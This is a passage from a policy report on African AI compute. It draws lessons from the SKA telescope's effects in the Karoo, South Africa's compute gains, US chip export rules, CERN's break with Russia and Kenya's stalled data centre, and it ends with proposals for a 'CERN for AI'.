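South Africa has little power over the Observatory's budget but a great deal over the land around the telescope. Radio telescopes detect signals so faint that a nearby mobile phone or petrol engine can swamp them. The Astronomy Geographic Advantage Act of 2007, passed five years before the site decision, lets the science minister restrict activities that interfere with astronomy, including mobile networks, mining, power lines, airfields, new housing, roads and railways. The minister can apply the Act anywhere in the Northern Cape, a province that makes up about 30% of the country, except in its capital, Kimberley. The protected zones around the SKA cover some 123,000 square kilometres, slightly more than Malawi, and the rules are stricter closer to the core.

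The state first bought two sheep farms for a prototype telescope of seven dishes. Sheep kept grazing among the dishes for about a year, and many residents assumed that farming and astronomy could coexist. Between 2016 and 2018 the state bought another 32 farms under a compulsory programme, which brought the core to about 130,000 hectares. Farming there has ended, and the land is now the Meerkat National Park, which local people can visit only on occasional guided tours. Farmers reportedly received more than the market price, but confidentiality agreements make this hard to check.

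A study for the SKA's own environmental assessment estimated in 2016 that the local economy would lose about 31 million rand a year and more than 1,500 jobs because of the purchases. Of the 31 million, 16 million would come from lost farm output and 9 million from related businesses. The project reported that it had invested 220 million rand in the Northern Cape by the end of 2016, or about 24 million a year since 2008, and had created 7,284 jobs.

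The two sets of figures are hard to compare because one is a forecast of permanent losses and the other is a count of past spending. The project also did not say how many of its jobs were permanent. If the average job lasted three months, 7,284 of them would amount to about 200 full-time posts over the nine years. Much larger contracts have followed since 2016. The losses and gains also went to different people. White farmers owned the commercial sheep farms, while most people in the towns are poor, Afrikaans-speaking and "coloured" in apartheid's terms. In the four nearest towns, about 70% of households received government grants.

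Many of these residents had expected the telescope to bring work and weaken the old racial hierarchy. Some fear that the radio rules will obstruct their unsettled claims to land near the core. The project connected 219 farms to the internet, supported eight schools and paid for bursaries and a computer laboratory. But its managers had not planned to do the work of a local government, and one employee complained that "everything becomes the SKA's fault or the SKA's problem to solve".

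A fibre line carries even the telescope's data out of the province to Cape Town, and astronomers anywhere can work on it from there (Patel, 2026, *Northern Cape premier pushes SKA to boost Science skills*). In July 2026 the provincial premier was still pressing the project to build more scientific skills locally.

### The San agreement and the argument over evidence

The |Xam, a San people, lived on this land before settlers and colonial governments killed many of them and drove out most of the rest. The South African project opened talks in 2012 with the South African San Council, a national body, and the two later signed a memorandum of understanding. *Star Stories* (Binneman and Davis, 2020) describes their joint work on San astronomy, heritage and community projects rather than rights to the land. One product was *Shared Sky*, an exhibition that combined San stories with those of the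 Wajarri, the Aboriginal people connected with the Australian site.

It is unclear whether the council can speak for people of |Xam descent around Carnarvon, who have no representative organisation of their own. An agreement with a national council was probably the best the project could get quickly, but it does not show that those descendants consented.

Most of the published criticism of the SKA in the Karoo comes from Cherryl Walker, Davide Chinigò and colleagues, who worked through a research chair in the sociology of land at Stellenbosch University. They drew on documents, observation and interviews, including Chinigò's interviews with white farmers in March 2016, when the land purchases were beginning. Chinigò and Walker conclude that the area around the telescope is best understood as a "sacrifice zone", whose residents bear burdens for the benefit of people elsewhere. They argue that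 benefits to science and the nation do not automatically reach the Karoo, and that residents should help decide what would compensate them. They do not claim that the project gave nothing back.

Binneman and Davis object that several of the group's earlier articles relied mainly on online documents and selected people from one community. They say Walker and Chinigò never explained how they identified a widespread demand among |Xam descendants for access to the land. They also accuse the critics of leaving out all the project's social investment.

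The objection about samples is fair. Such interviews can show that a grievance exists and what it is about, but not how many people share it. One farmer told Chinigò that the project would affect 46,000 people, roughly the population of the three surrounding municipalities. There is also less separate evidence than one would expect from the number of articles. Walker and Chinigò wrote or edited much of this work from 2018 to 2025, according to the chair's publication list, Cosmopolitan Karoo's *Research Outputs*.

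The charge of omission does not hold for Chinigò and Walker's 2020 article, which lists the project's spending, jobs and school programmes. Binneman's article discloses that Binneman had a stake in the dispute as the project's stakeholder manager. Its fieldwork consisted of interviews with six San leaders at a festival in 2017. The interviews covered stars and what the San and the project could learn from each other, so they cannot show whether people near Carnarvon wanted land. The critics had less obvious reason for bias, since the National Research Foundation, which runs South Africa's part of the SKA, helped to fund their chair.

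*The square kilometre array and local development mandates in the Karoo* (Gastrow and Oppelt, 2019) reached a more balanced conclusion. It found significant benefits and significant losses for local people, and disagreement about what the project owed them. The study appeared in a journal issue that Walker and Chinigò co-edited, so it is not fully independent of their work. Still, there is little dispute that the state took far more land than residents had first expected, and that people with little influence over the project had to live with the restrictions.

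### What South Africa gained

South Africa itself has gained a great deal. It designed and largely built MeerKAT, which opened in July 2018, and astronomers had published more than 500 articles containing its data by mid-2025, according to SKAO's *South Africa*. The country had put about 4 billion rand into the SKA project by 2018/19 and expected to spend about 10 billion by the time it was finished. Because South Africa paid for MeerKAT and owns it, the country's own observatory can set the telescope's access rules, including the preference for local doctoral students. Hosting alone would not have given it this power.

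Since 2005 the South African observatory has awarded about 1,700 bursaries, from undergraduate to doctoral level. Catherine Cesarsky, who then chaired the SKA Observatory's council, said in 2022 that at least 30% of the bursaries had to go to people from other African countries. If that rule had applied from the start, it would account for about 500 of them. These bursaries may be the most valuable result so far for the partner countries, although graduates who return home will find few telescopes to work on.

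South African companies have also won substantial contracts. The largest that SKAO describes went to the Power Adenco joint venture in 2022 for electricity, fibre and roads on the site. It was worth 890 million rand (about €53 million), or about 7% of the €776 million in contracts that the Observatory had awarded by about August 2024, and it required the joint venture to offer some of the work to local subcontractors. A firm near Stellenbosch supplies receivers for the dishes and has since won work on an American telescope. Firms in the partner countries have no comparable claim to contracts, because fair work return benefits only countries that pay in.

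The gain that matters most for AI compute is ilifu, the research cloud at the University of Cape Town (UCT). The Inter-University Institute for Data Intensive Astronomy (IDIA) runs ilifu. UCT, the University of the Western Cape and the University of Pretoria created IDIA to handle the huge amounts of data from MeerKAT and later the SKA (Campbell, 2026, *UCT celebrates tenth birthday of institute focused on processing astronomical data*). UCT reports that ilifu has supported more than 1,000 astronomers and biologists since 2015 and now has over 600 active users, twice the ACI's third-year target.

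Reusing ilifu's software and staff makes the ACI much more likely to work on time, because the staff have already spent a decade learning how such a system fails. It also means that one hosting decision has led to another. The telescope brought the data to Cape Town, the data justified a research cloud, and the cloud's staff and software made UCT a natural place for an AI cluster. All three universities in the institute are South African. A university in Lusaka or Antananarivo hoping to host the next cluster would have to compete with that experience.

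### A compute consortium with one strong host

African institutions need not avoid a strong host. A cluster needs reliable power, a fast network and experienced engineers, and spreading a few GPUs over nine countries would require all three in each country. The African VLBI Network tried to convert old dishes in several countries and completed one conversion. A researcher in Accra can use GPUs in another country, whereas a VLBI array needs dishes in different places. The machines can be in one place if the other members have votes and guaranteed time.

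The partners need those guarantees in writing before the host wins its funding. South Africa needed its eight partners most before May 2012, because their names made the bid African. A university applying for money to build a continental cluster likewise needs other universities in its application, but it can manage without them once the grant has arrived and the machines are running. Funders could help by withholding part of the money until the partners have signed an agreement that gives them seats on the governing body.

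A consortium should also avoid leaving all its partners' benefits to a second phase. Suppose it plans to install 800 GPUs at the host university and, later, 25 at each of eight partners. At 80% availability, 25 GPUs supply 175,200 GPU-hours a year. The founding agreement could give each partner that many hours a year on the host's cluster from the first day until its own GPUs are working. Together, the eight partners would receive a quarter of the cluster's computing time, and they would keep it if the money for the second phase never came. The host would have a reason to help build the partners' sites, because it would get that time back once their GPUs were working.

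A host that had paid for all 800 GPUs itself would probably refuse this arrangement, with some justification. It suits a cluster like the ACI better, because donors are paying for the cluster and want it to serve several countries. Partners that receive hours this way should still pay their share of the electricity and support costs, or the host will come to see them as a burden.

The agreement should also cover jobs. All four of the ACI's new technical posts are at UCT. If every later post goes there too, the partners will have trained users but nobody who could run a cluster of their own. A consortium could reserve some posts for engineers from partner universities, who would work at the host for a year or two and then support users at home. Some would stay in Cape Town, where the opportunities are better, so the partner universities would need a permanent job ready for each engineer.

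A cluster will disturb its neighbours much less than a radio telescope does. At Cassava's 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, 800 GPUs need about 2 megawatts and a large room, and people nearby can keep using their phones. A host that plans to expand can still learn from the Karoo, where farmers who had accepted a telescope that would take up two farms felt deceived when the project needed 34. A university that expects to grow from 800 GPUs to 8,000 will need 20 megawatts, and it should tell the city and the people who share its power supply before it installs the first GPU.

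## What dependence means for a compute facility

A university can own its cluster, house it on campus and write its rules, and still lose use of it because somebody elsewhere stops paying, selling or giving permission. One way to test for this dependence is to imagine one outside party withdrawing tomorrow and ask what would stop, how soon, and what could replace it.

Dependence on a supplier matters most when the cluster would halt before the operators could replace that supplier. If a replacement takes two months and the cluster can run for six without the supplier, a withdrawal means some extra work for the operators, but if the cluster would halt the same day, its users have no machine for two months. An outside party that could cause such a gap rarely needs to do so, because the possibility alone lets it raise its price or add a condition.

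Ordinary trade does not create this kind of dependence. If one of the companies that sell UCT racks and cables closed, another could deliver the same goods within weeks. Mutual reliance is also different, because both sides lose if either leaves. The SKA Observatory needs South Africa's radio-quiet land, South Africa needs the Observatory's budget, and neither could easily find another partner. Mutual reliance can still be lopsided. Nvidia sells chips to Cassava and owns some of Cassava's shares, but losing that customer would barely affect Nvidia, whereas Cassava's expansion could end without Nvidia's chips.

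### What stops, and how soon

When the grid fails, batteries can keep a cluster running for only minutes. Diesel generators can replace the grid for hours or days, but training models on diesel for months would be prohibitively expensive. Large sites therefore negotiate their own supply. Awonusi warns in *The grid inside the grid* (2026) that these deals may create "private power islands inside public systems", which would make the site's power more secure but leave its neighbours with an unreliable grid.

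A facility that loses skilled staff may struggle to fix its next serious fault. Four engineers can run a modest cluster, but if two leave for better-paid jobs, a failed storage system may stay broken for weeks. Hiring replacements takes months, and training someone locally takes longer. The supplier's engineers could fill the gap, but the facility would then depend on the supplier for repairs as well as chips.

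Nobody can take open-source software such as OpenStack or Ceph away from UCT, because the licences let anyone keep and change the code. But programs that run on Nvidia's GPUs mostly rely on CUDA, the company's platform for programming its own chips. A team that uses a common library such as PyTorch can often move to another maker's chips with modest changes, but a team that has written its own low-level CUDA code may need months. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that public compute facilities use open standards and portable workloads, meaning jobs that can move to another machine without much rewriting. A facility could check that its jobs are portable once a year by renting a few of another maker's chips for a day and running typical jobs on them. It should also not let an outside company run its user accounts, since that company could lock everyone out at once.

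After a donor leaves, a cluster can keep running only if someone else pays its bills. At 2.5 kilowatts each, 100 GPUs use about 2.2 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about 220,000 US dollars at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, before salaries. A reserve fund that covers a year of these costs would give the university a year to find another source of money. It may need that long, because most African governments do not spend significant sums on AI, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026), which found that infrastructure money came mostly from large foreign technology companies. Operators also have to replace servers and chips every few years, which ISS African Futures' *Data centre investments are a gamble for Africa* gives as one reason such investments are risky.

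Losing the supply of new chips would take the longest to cause trouble, provided the facility owns the chips it already has. If 3% of a cluster's 1,000 GPUs failed each year and the operators could buy no more, 885 would still work after four years. By then they would be far behind newer chips, so the university would be unable to compete in research long before the cluster stopped working. A facility that rents its chips could lose them on the day the contract ends.

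A facility could buy from AMD instead of Nvidia, but AMD is also American and subject to the same export laws, so the facility would still need American permission. Chinese companies are the main alternative. New Lines Institute's *Accelerating U.S.-Africa Tech Collaboration* describes Huawei's cloud data centres in Egypt and Nigeria, and a partnership between Alibaba Cloud and the South African company BCX to serve South Africa and Mozambique. Switching to a Chinese company would replace one distant supplier with another, and users would have to change their code. But a buyer that could credibly switch would get better terms from both American and Chinese suppliers.

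### The US rules on chips

Legal permission is the hardest input to replace, because a facility cannot buy it from another supplier. American export law still applies to advanced chips once they are abroad, including when their first owner resells them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, decides which shipments need a licence. Whether a licence is needed can depend on the destination, on who owns the buyer and, since 19 November 2026, on who uses the chips remotely.

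Exporting advanced chips to most African countries, including South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria, does not require a licence because of the destination alone. The exceptions are countries in three groups, which cover national-security concerns (D:1), missile technology (D:4) and US arms embargoes (D:5). BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists Egypt under missile technology, and the Democratic Republic of Congo, the Central African Republic and Eritrea under arms embargoes. The November rule restored licence requirements for advanced chips going to all three groups, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. New chips for Cassava and Vodafone's site in Egypt would therefore normally need a licence, while the same chips for Cape Town would not.

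The export rules can apply to a buyer anywhere because of who owns it. China is also in the arms-embargo group, and CMTradeLaw's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that companies with headquarters in that group or in Macau need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate. A Chinese cloud company therefore needs American permission to put advanced Nvidia chips in a Kenyan data centre, which makes it a weaker substitute for an American provider.

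Until November, those companies could still rent the chips. BIS had held since 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power remotely, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires suppliers of advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will use the chips to provide a "significant volume" of computing to organisations headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS decides applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop.

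"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and about 758 H200s reach the threshold. A newer Nvidia B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 333 are enough. Unless BIS raises the threshold, it will cover smaller clusters as chips improve.

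A university cluster of 100 H200s (about 1.6 million TPP) could not reach the threshold even if it gave every chip to a Chinese company. Cassava's Cape Town site has about 31 million TPP, so it could serve Chinese companies without a licence only if they used less than about 38% of the site. Cassava would have to count a Johannesburg firm with a Chinese parent as Chinese, but a Chinese student enrolled at UCT should not count towards the total, because the rule depends on where an organisation has its headquarters.

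Regional pools need more care because the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work as one system. If Nigeria, Kenya, Senegal and Rwanda put their GPUs under one scheduler, American officials could count them together towards the threshold. A pool that admitted a university in Kinshasa or Asmara would also be serving an organisation from an arms-embargoed country. A few dozen GPUs for each such university would not matter, but the pool's staff would have to track the total.

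The licensing duty continues after delivery, so if a data centre starts serving covered customers above the threshold years later, its owner or operator needs a licence then, even if someone else imported the chips. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". BIS also says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or new licence requirements for chips. A university that follows the rules could therefore lose access to new GPUs because its government tolerates smuggling by others.

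The rule requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt in these countries if the supplier reports the shipments. If the Secretary added an African country, Microsoft could keep equipping its data centres there while the national university waited for a licence.

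These rules also change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme, and it formally repealed the scheme in the November rule. The public can comment on the new rule until January 2027. A cluster bought today will probably operate under several versions of American law before its chips wear out, and African governments have no vote on any of them.

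### CERN and Russia

CERN's break with Russia shows what happens when a shared facility itself ends cooperation with a partner. The Soviet Union and CERN first formalised their cooperation in 1967, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024), and Russian physicists later worked on the Large Hadron Collider under five-year agreements. Russia was an observer on CERN's council but never a member state. CERN suspended its observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024).

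The CERN council said in June 2022 that it intended to end the agreements with Russia and Belarus, and confirmed this in December 2023. The agreements renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' written notice, so the council could let them expire. CERN (2023) set the end dates at 27 June 2024 for Belarus and 30 November 2024 for Russia. A spokeswoman for Russia's foreign ministry called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", but Russia had no vote on the council and no way to block it.

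CERN's break with Russian institutes affected about 500 of the roughly 17,000 scientists who use CERN, according to The Moscow Times' *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted* (2024). The Kyiv Independent's *CERN ends cooperation with Russian institutes* (2024) put the number at about 350. Those affected were therefore at most about 3% of users. Because CERN ended relations with institutions rather than with all Russians, those who worked for institutes in other countries could stay, and around 90 had moved to other laboratories by September 2024.

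The other exception was the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, which CERN treats as an international organisation although it is in Russia. Scientists from Russian institutes might therefore still have been able to work with CERN through the Joint Institute. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reported that CERN's leaders later limited this route to people who had worked with CERN before. This is weak evidence because the report relies on one unnamed source, who said CERN had told staff only verbally.

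Physicists at Moscow institutes who needed the highest-energy collisions had no substitute for the Large Hadron Collider, because no other collider matches it and they could not build one. CERN also lost people and expertise, and The Insider's source expected the areas they worked in to suffer. But CERN could continue without these people, who made up 3% of its users, so it depended on them much less than they depended on it.

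The Russian institutes had more than two years' warning after CERN's council first declared that it intended to let their five-year agreement expire. Many compute contracts give far less. A university that uses another country's cluster should ask for a notice period long enough to finish a project and move its data, and for a rule that lets researchers keep their accounts if they move to another institution. It would be safer still as a voting member, because expelling an SKA Member requires the agreement of all the others, whereas CERN only had to let the agreement expire.

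### Counting who invests in African AI

The companies that sell and rent AI compute in Africa have a similar advantage, according to *Financing Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Hung, Adan and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers 46 projects publicly announced from 2019 to 2025, worth 12.7 billion US dollars in total, and examines who invested in each layer of the industry's value chain. Global data-centre operators, the largest cloud companies and development banks dominated the investment, and the projects clustered in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt.

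Capital and physical infrastructure accounted for 73% of the funding, or about 9.3 billion dollars. But control was concentrated in the compute layer, among a few global technology firms. Hung and colleagues call this "asymmetrical interdependence". The firms need sites, power and customers in Africa, and African users need the firms' computing, but the firms have more say. A local investor could own a building full of servers and have no power to set the price of a GPU-hour or decide who may buy one.

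The 73% is a share of money by type of spending, not a measure of foreign control. The method cannot show that anyone built what they announced, or that a technology firm has ever used its position to cut off an African customer. A few large announcements can dominate a total of 12.7 billion, and a university cluster that nobody publicised would not appear. The study, which is under review at a journal, gives good grounds for asking who controls the compute layer. It does not show that any particular facility is dependent, because a count of investments leaves out the facility's contracts and the substitutes available to it.

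*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (July 2026) describes Africa's position more hopefully as "negotiated interdependence", citing the African Union's preference for shared regional infrastructure over 55 national systems. It estimates that the continent has roughly 15,000 GPUs, fewer than are planned for a single campus in the United Arab Emirates. With so few GPUs, African governments negotiate from a weak position. The paper also lists a billion-dollar data centre in Kenya as "under development", though the project was in serious trouble at the time.

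### Kenya's stalled data centre

Microsoft and G42, an Emirati technology company, announced the Kenyan project in 2024. According to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026), G42 and its partners were to build a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria to support a new East African region of Microsoft's Azure cloud. If the 46 projects Hung and colleagues counted include this one, its billion dollars would make up about 8% of their total investment.

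The trouble seems to have started with electricity. Al Jazeera reported in June 2026 that President William Ruto had warned that a facility of this size would need substantial new power generation (republished by the Dominican Republic Post as *Who will control Africa's AI infrastructure, and at what cost?*, 2026). The article also mentioned reported discussions of long-term commitments linked to computing capacity. Kenyan officials maintained that talks were continuing, but by August Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* described the project as suspended. In September Microsoft appointed a government relations specialist to lead its East African business. Whitehead's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026) called Olkaria the company's most stalled African project.

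The long-term commitments deserve as much attention as the power, because they can fix a price for years. If a government promised to pay for 1,000 GPUs for ten years at 2 dollars an hour each, whether or not anyone used them, it would owe 17.5 million dollars a year. If the market price fell to 1 dollar after four years, which is plausible for ageing chips, the government would overpay by about 53 million dollars over the remaining six. The terms discussed in Kenya are not public, so they may have been much better or worse than this.

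Kenya has lost little so far, because Olkaria has no running service that the companies could switch off. It would be much more exposed once ministries and hospitals had moved their systems into the new cloud region, so its best chance to negotiate is before then. Priyal Singh, an analyst at the consultancy Signal Risk, told Al Jazeera that competition among the world's AI powers gives African states more room for manoeuvre. That is probably true of Kenya, but the companies can also choose to build where power is already available.

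Another investor, the Greek company Amaco Energy Group, wants to spend 1.5 billion dollars on an AI data centre in Mombasa with its own power supply, according to *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* (Whitehead, 2026). If the company builds it, a shortage on the national grid would not stop the machines, but customers would rely on one firm for both computing and electricity.

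Data laws can strengthen such a position. TechCabal Insights' *Africa's AI sovereignty problem is really an energy problem* reports that Kenya requires a local copy of all personal data, and argues that localisation rules without enough local infrastructure can favour large multinationals. If one company owned the only large data centre in a country, a stricter law that kept data in the country would leave its customers with no alternative, because they couldn't switch to a foreign one.

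### A university cluster and a commercial site

The same test gives different results for two kinds of African facility. One is a university cluster of about 100 GPUs that foreign donors paid for, like the African Compute Initiative. The other is a commercial site of about 2,000 GPUs from one supplier, like Cassava's.

| Input | Donor-funded university cluster | Commercial site with one supplier's chips |
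| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Salaries and repairs stop soon after the grant ends, unless the university pays | Expansion stops first; other lenders or higher prices may fill the gap |
| Chips | Nothing stops at first, but the cluster becomes outdated; other makers' chips are a possible substitute | Growth stops within months; a new supplier means new software for many customers |
| Software | Open-source systems keep running; GPU software slowly ages | The same, but any paid tools may stop when their licences expire |
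| Skilled staff | Repairs stop at the first serious fault; replacements take months | Repairs slow down; the company can offer higher pay |
| Electricity | Work stops in minutes; a generator can cover short cuts | Work stops in minutes; generators for 5 megawatts are costly to run |
| Legal permission | New American chips stop; existing ones keep working | The same, and serving the wrong customers can itself cause the loss |

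Money is the university's most urgent weakness, because its grant has an end date and will run out even if the donors never quarrel with it or threaten it. UCT's plan to bring the cluster into its normal equipment budget is a good substitute if the university sets the money aside. Staffing is the next most urgent weakness, since two resignations could do more damage in the first year than a complete ban on new chips.

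The commercial site has paying customers and can survive the loss of one lender, but its business plan depends on a steady supply of new chips. Buying a tenth of the next batch from another maker would make the site somewhat less efficient, because engineers would have to support two systems. In return, the company would learn how hard it is to switch suppliers, and its main supplier would know that the company could switch.

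A university that rents time at the commercial site has to repeat the test, with the site's owner as the outside party. Its work could stop when the contract ends, and the alternatives are foreign clouds that charge in dollars or a small academic cluster with a queue. Moving from an American cloud to Cape Town brings the hardware closer, but the university still rents it. The university can at least keep copies of its data and model weights elsewhere, so its teams can resume work as soon as they find other GPUs.

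### How much self-sufficiency is enough

Few people who study African AI think the continent can supply everything itself. TechCabal's *AI is now a geopolitical asset* (2026) argues that the cost is too great, and reports that governments are pursuing a hybrid strategy in which foreigners provide capital while African states keep more control over data and computing. No country is self-sufficient in advanced chips. American companies design most of them, and a Taiwanese company makes them with machines from the Netherlands. A column in Semafor goes further, arguing that control of digital infrastructure comes from planning it rather than owning it. On this view, a regulator that decides how systems connect and what data they collect can safely let private firms build them.

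ISS Africa, a research institute, replies that whoever owns or hosts important AI infrastructure could use it for political or economic leverage, and that investment from within Africa is the only path to meaningful sovereignty. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) makes a related argument about "weaponized interdependence", in which a state that controls a central point in a network uses it to coerce everyone who has to pass through it. The American chip rules are a real example, because a Kenyan regulator cannot make the US government grant a licence, however good its planning.

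The reply is right about the risk, but its remedy is too ambitious. By ISS Africa's own figures, Africa needs 130 to 170 billion dollars a year for infrastructure of all kinds, and current investment is 80 billion. If African money had to fill that gap before researchers could have secure access to GPUs, they would wait for decades. African ownership would not remove the need for an American licence either, since a cluster owned entirely by African governments would still contain chips subject to American law.

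Owning GPUs does help protect work that would stop quickly if a dispute cut off access to rented ones. The Habari Network argues for regional hubs over rented compute partly for this reason, but it also warns that Africa has many "white elephant" projects that failed to deliver, and that a hub built before it has customers could become another. A group of universities could limit that risk by owning only enough GPUs for work it cannot interrupt, such as a language service for clinics, and renting more for large training runs that can wait.

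Two such groups in different countries could also promise each other emergency time. If each had 1,000 GPUs and set aside 5% of its usable hours, the other could count on the equivalent of 40 GPUs running continuously. During a power failure or budget crisis in one country, that group's essential services would keep running in the other. Neither group could exploit the arrangement much, because each would need the same help some day. The arrangement would not protect them if the US government blocked chip sales to both, but the GPUs they already owned would keep working while they looked for another supplier.

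## How far a compute cluster resembles a telescope or an accelerator

Anyone who borrows rules from CERN or the SKA for an AI cluster is arguing by analogy. Joint ownership, merit review and open results have worked for accelerators and telescopes. A cluster is also an expensive machine that many scientists want to use, so the same rules should work for it. That conclusion depends on five premises about the machine:

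1. It costs too much for one owner.
2. The owners can share its results without loss.
3. Experts can rank its possible uses.
4. It stays useful for decades.
5. It is hard to misuse.

Five features help states build and run a scientific machine together. High cost gives them a reason to share it, and results that everyone can use leave them less to quarrel over. If experts can rank the proposed projects, states don't have to bargain over each one. If the machine will last a long time, it is worth spending years on a treaty. And if it can do little harm, nobody has to watch its users closely. All five are roughly true of the Large Hadron Collider, but some are far from true of AI compute.

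### Cost and useful life

Whether a cluster costs too much for one owner depends on what the owner wants to train. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the world's leading cluster would cost 5.7 billion US dollars in 2026 and 20.6 billion in 2028. Few states could pay for that alone. But if a server with eight GPUs costs 400,000 dollars, a thousand GPUs cost about 50 million. Nigeria, Kenya or South Africa could afford that without partners if its government made it a priority.

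Unlike an accelerator ring, which is useless when half built, a cluster can also be built in parts, and half of one does about half the work. Chatham House, a British policy institute, pointed out in 2024 that this could let an AI facility grow much faster than earlier scientific megaprojects. It also makes partners easier to lose, because a dissatisfied university can leave and buy a few servers, whereas a CERN member cannot build its own collider.

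Partners have more reason to stay if they want to train a model too large for any of them alone. Abecassis and colleagues observe that the cost of running a model grows with the number of people who use it in each country, while the cost of training it is the same however many countries share it. Pooling therefore saves the most money on large training runs and much less on the fine-tuning and everyday use that most African researchers need now.

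The machines differ most in how long they last. South Africa's dish at Hartebeesthoek has worked since 1961, whereas Rob Simmonds estimates that a cluster loses most of its value in 18 months. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same money would buy 32 times as much ten years after the owners bought their cluster. Under rules like the SKA's, Members could not withdraw until those ten years had passed. Owners of a cluster should therefore commit to a schedule of replacements rather than to a particular machine. The building, power connection, trained staff and datasets last longer, so a long agreement makes sense for those.

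### Sharing results and ranking uses

AI models, like physics papers, cost almost nothing to copy, but some are worth more to an owner if nobody else has them. A measurement of the Higgs boson is just as useful to France after Germany has read it. A company that sells a credit-scoring model loses customers once anyone can download it, and an army that can find flaws in a rival's software loses that advantage when the rival gets the same model. Abecassis and colleagues expect countries with the most advanced AI to have little reason to share it, and compare AI with nuclear technology and cryptography, which governments have kept from foreign buyers.

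Most of what an African university cluster produces, such as speech recognisers and tools for clinics, will probably be less contentious, and sharing works well for these. The owners still need to agree in advance on who may delay the release of a valuable model, because once one exists, each owner will know how much it stands to gain or lose.

Expert ranking transfers better to AI, though it becomes harder. Astronomers on an SKA committee compare projects within one science, whereas judges for an AI cluster might have to compare a malaria model with a Hausa speech recogniser and a method for compressing neural networks, and no expert knows all three subjects. The owners could first divide the computing hours among fields, then have a separate panel rank the applications in each.

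But a panel that ranks applications by scientific quality has not checked them for danger. A project to predict which molecules are toxic may be excellent science and still help someone choose a poison. Chatham House adds that AI safety involves questions of values as well as technical ones, and that some risks appear only after people start using a system. Each application therefore needs a separate safety review by someone other than the scientific judges.

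### A machine that runs whatever users submit

The assumption that users can do little harm with a shared instrument holds for a telescope but not for a compute cluster. A cluster can run a fraud campaign as readily as a climate model, and the scheduling software can't distinguish the two by the number of GPUs requested.

Scientific megaprojects also rely on compute clusters, including the ilifu cloud and the SKA's regional data centres. For security, African planners can learn more from how CERN manages its computer accounts than from how it runs the collider. However, an unusual program is easier to spot at CERN, where users are mostly physicists doing similar work, than on a general AI cluster, where almost every program is unusual.

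### Early calls for a "CERN for AI"

Researchers and politicians have proposed a "CERN for AI" since at least 2023, without agreeing on what it would do. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI*, a list of statements kept by a European network of AI researchers, includes a June 2023 letter to the *Financial Times* that dismissed such talk as rhetoric. The network supported the idea and, according to Science|Business, joined the robotics association euRobotics in asking the European Union for €100 billion over six years. The EU's science advisers backed a more modest institute to help scientists use AI. A Commission source thought a pilot was most likely, which could not grow to full size before 2028.

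Other early proposals focused more on controlling AI than on supplying it to scientists. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, lists a Multinational AGI Consortium, which researchers suggested in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The consortium would have been a shared laboratory like CERN, but also the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced systems. CERN has never had such a monopoly, and physicists in the United States and Japan have always been free to build their own accelerators.

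In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposed that companies and countries gradually merge their most advanced AI work into one civilian project. He takes from CERN the idea that many countries build and manage expensive equipment together, openly and for peaceful purposes. He adds his own order of work, in which the partners would first build chips and data centres secure enough that nobody could steal a model, then work out how to make very capable AI safe, and only then try to build it. He concedes that the proposal lacks a detailed plan that would suit the interests of the companies and governments involved.

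Chatham House considered a smaller body that would study the safety of other people's models. It would copy CERN's public funding and council of states, which make it harder for a company or a single government to take control. Its main weakness would be that companies own the best models, so its researchers would have to ask Google or OpenAI for access, whereas CERN's physicists study particles from their own collider.

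### The plans of 2025 and the laboratory of 2026

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, is the most detailed plan for a European institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. The institution would cost €30 to 35 billion over its first three years, a figure taken from the centre's earlier report, *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues). The EU's existing AI Factories programme limited spending on computing to €400 million per site. Petropoulos and colleagues calculated that this would buy about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, while OpenAI and others were building clusters of more than 100,000.

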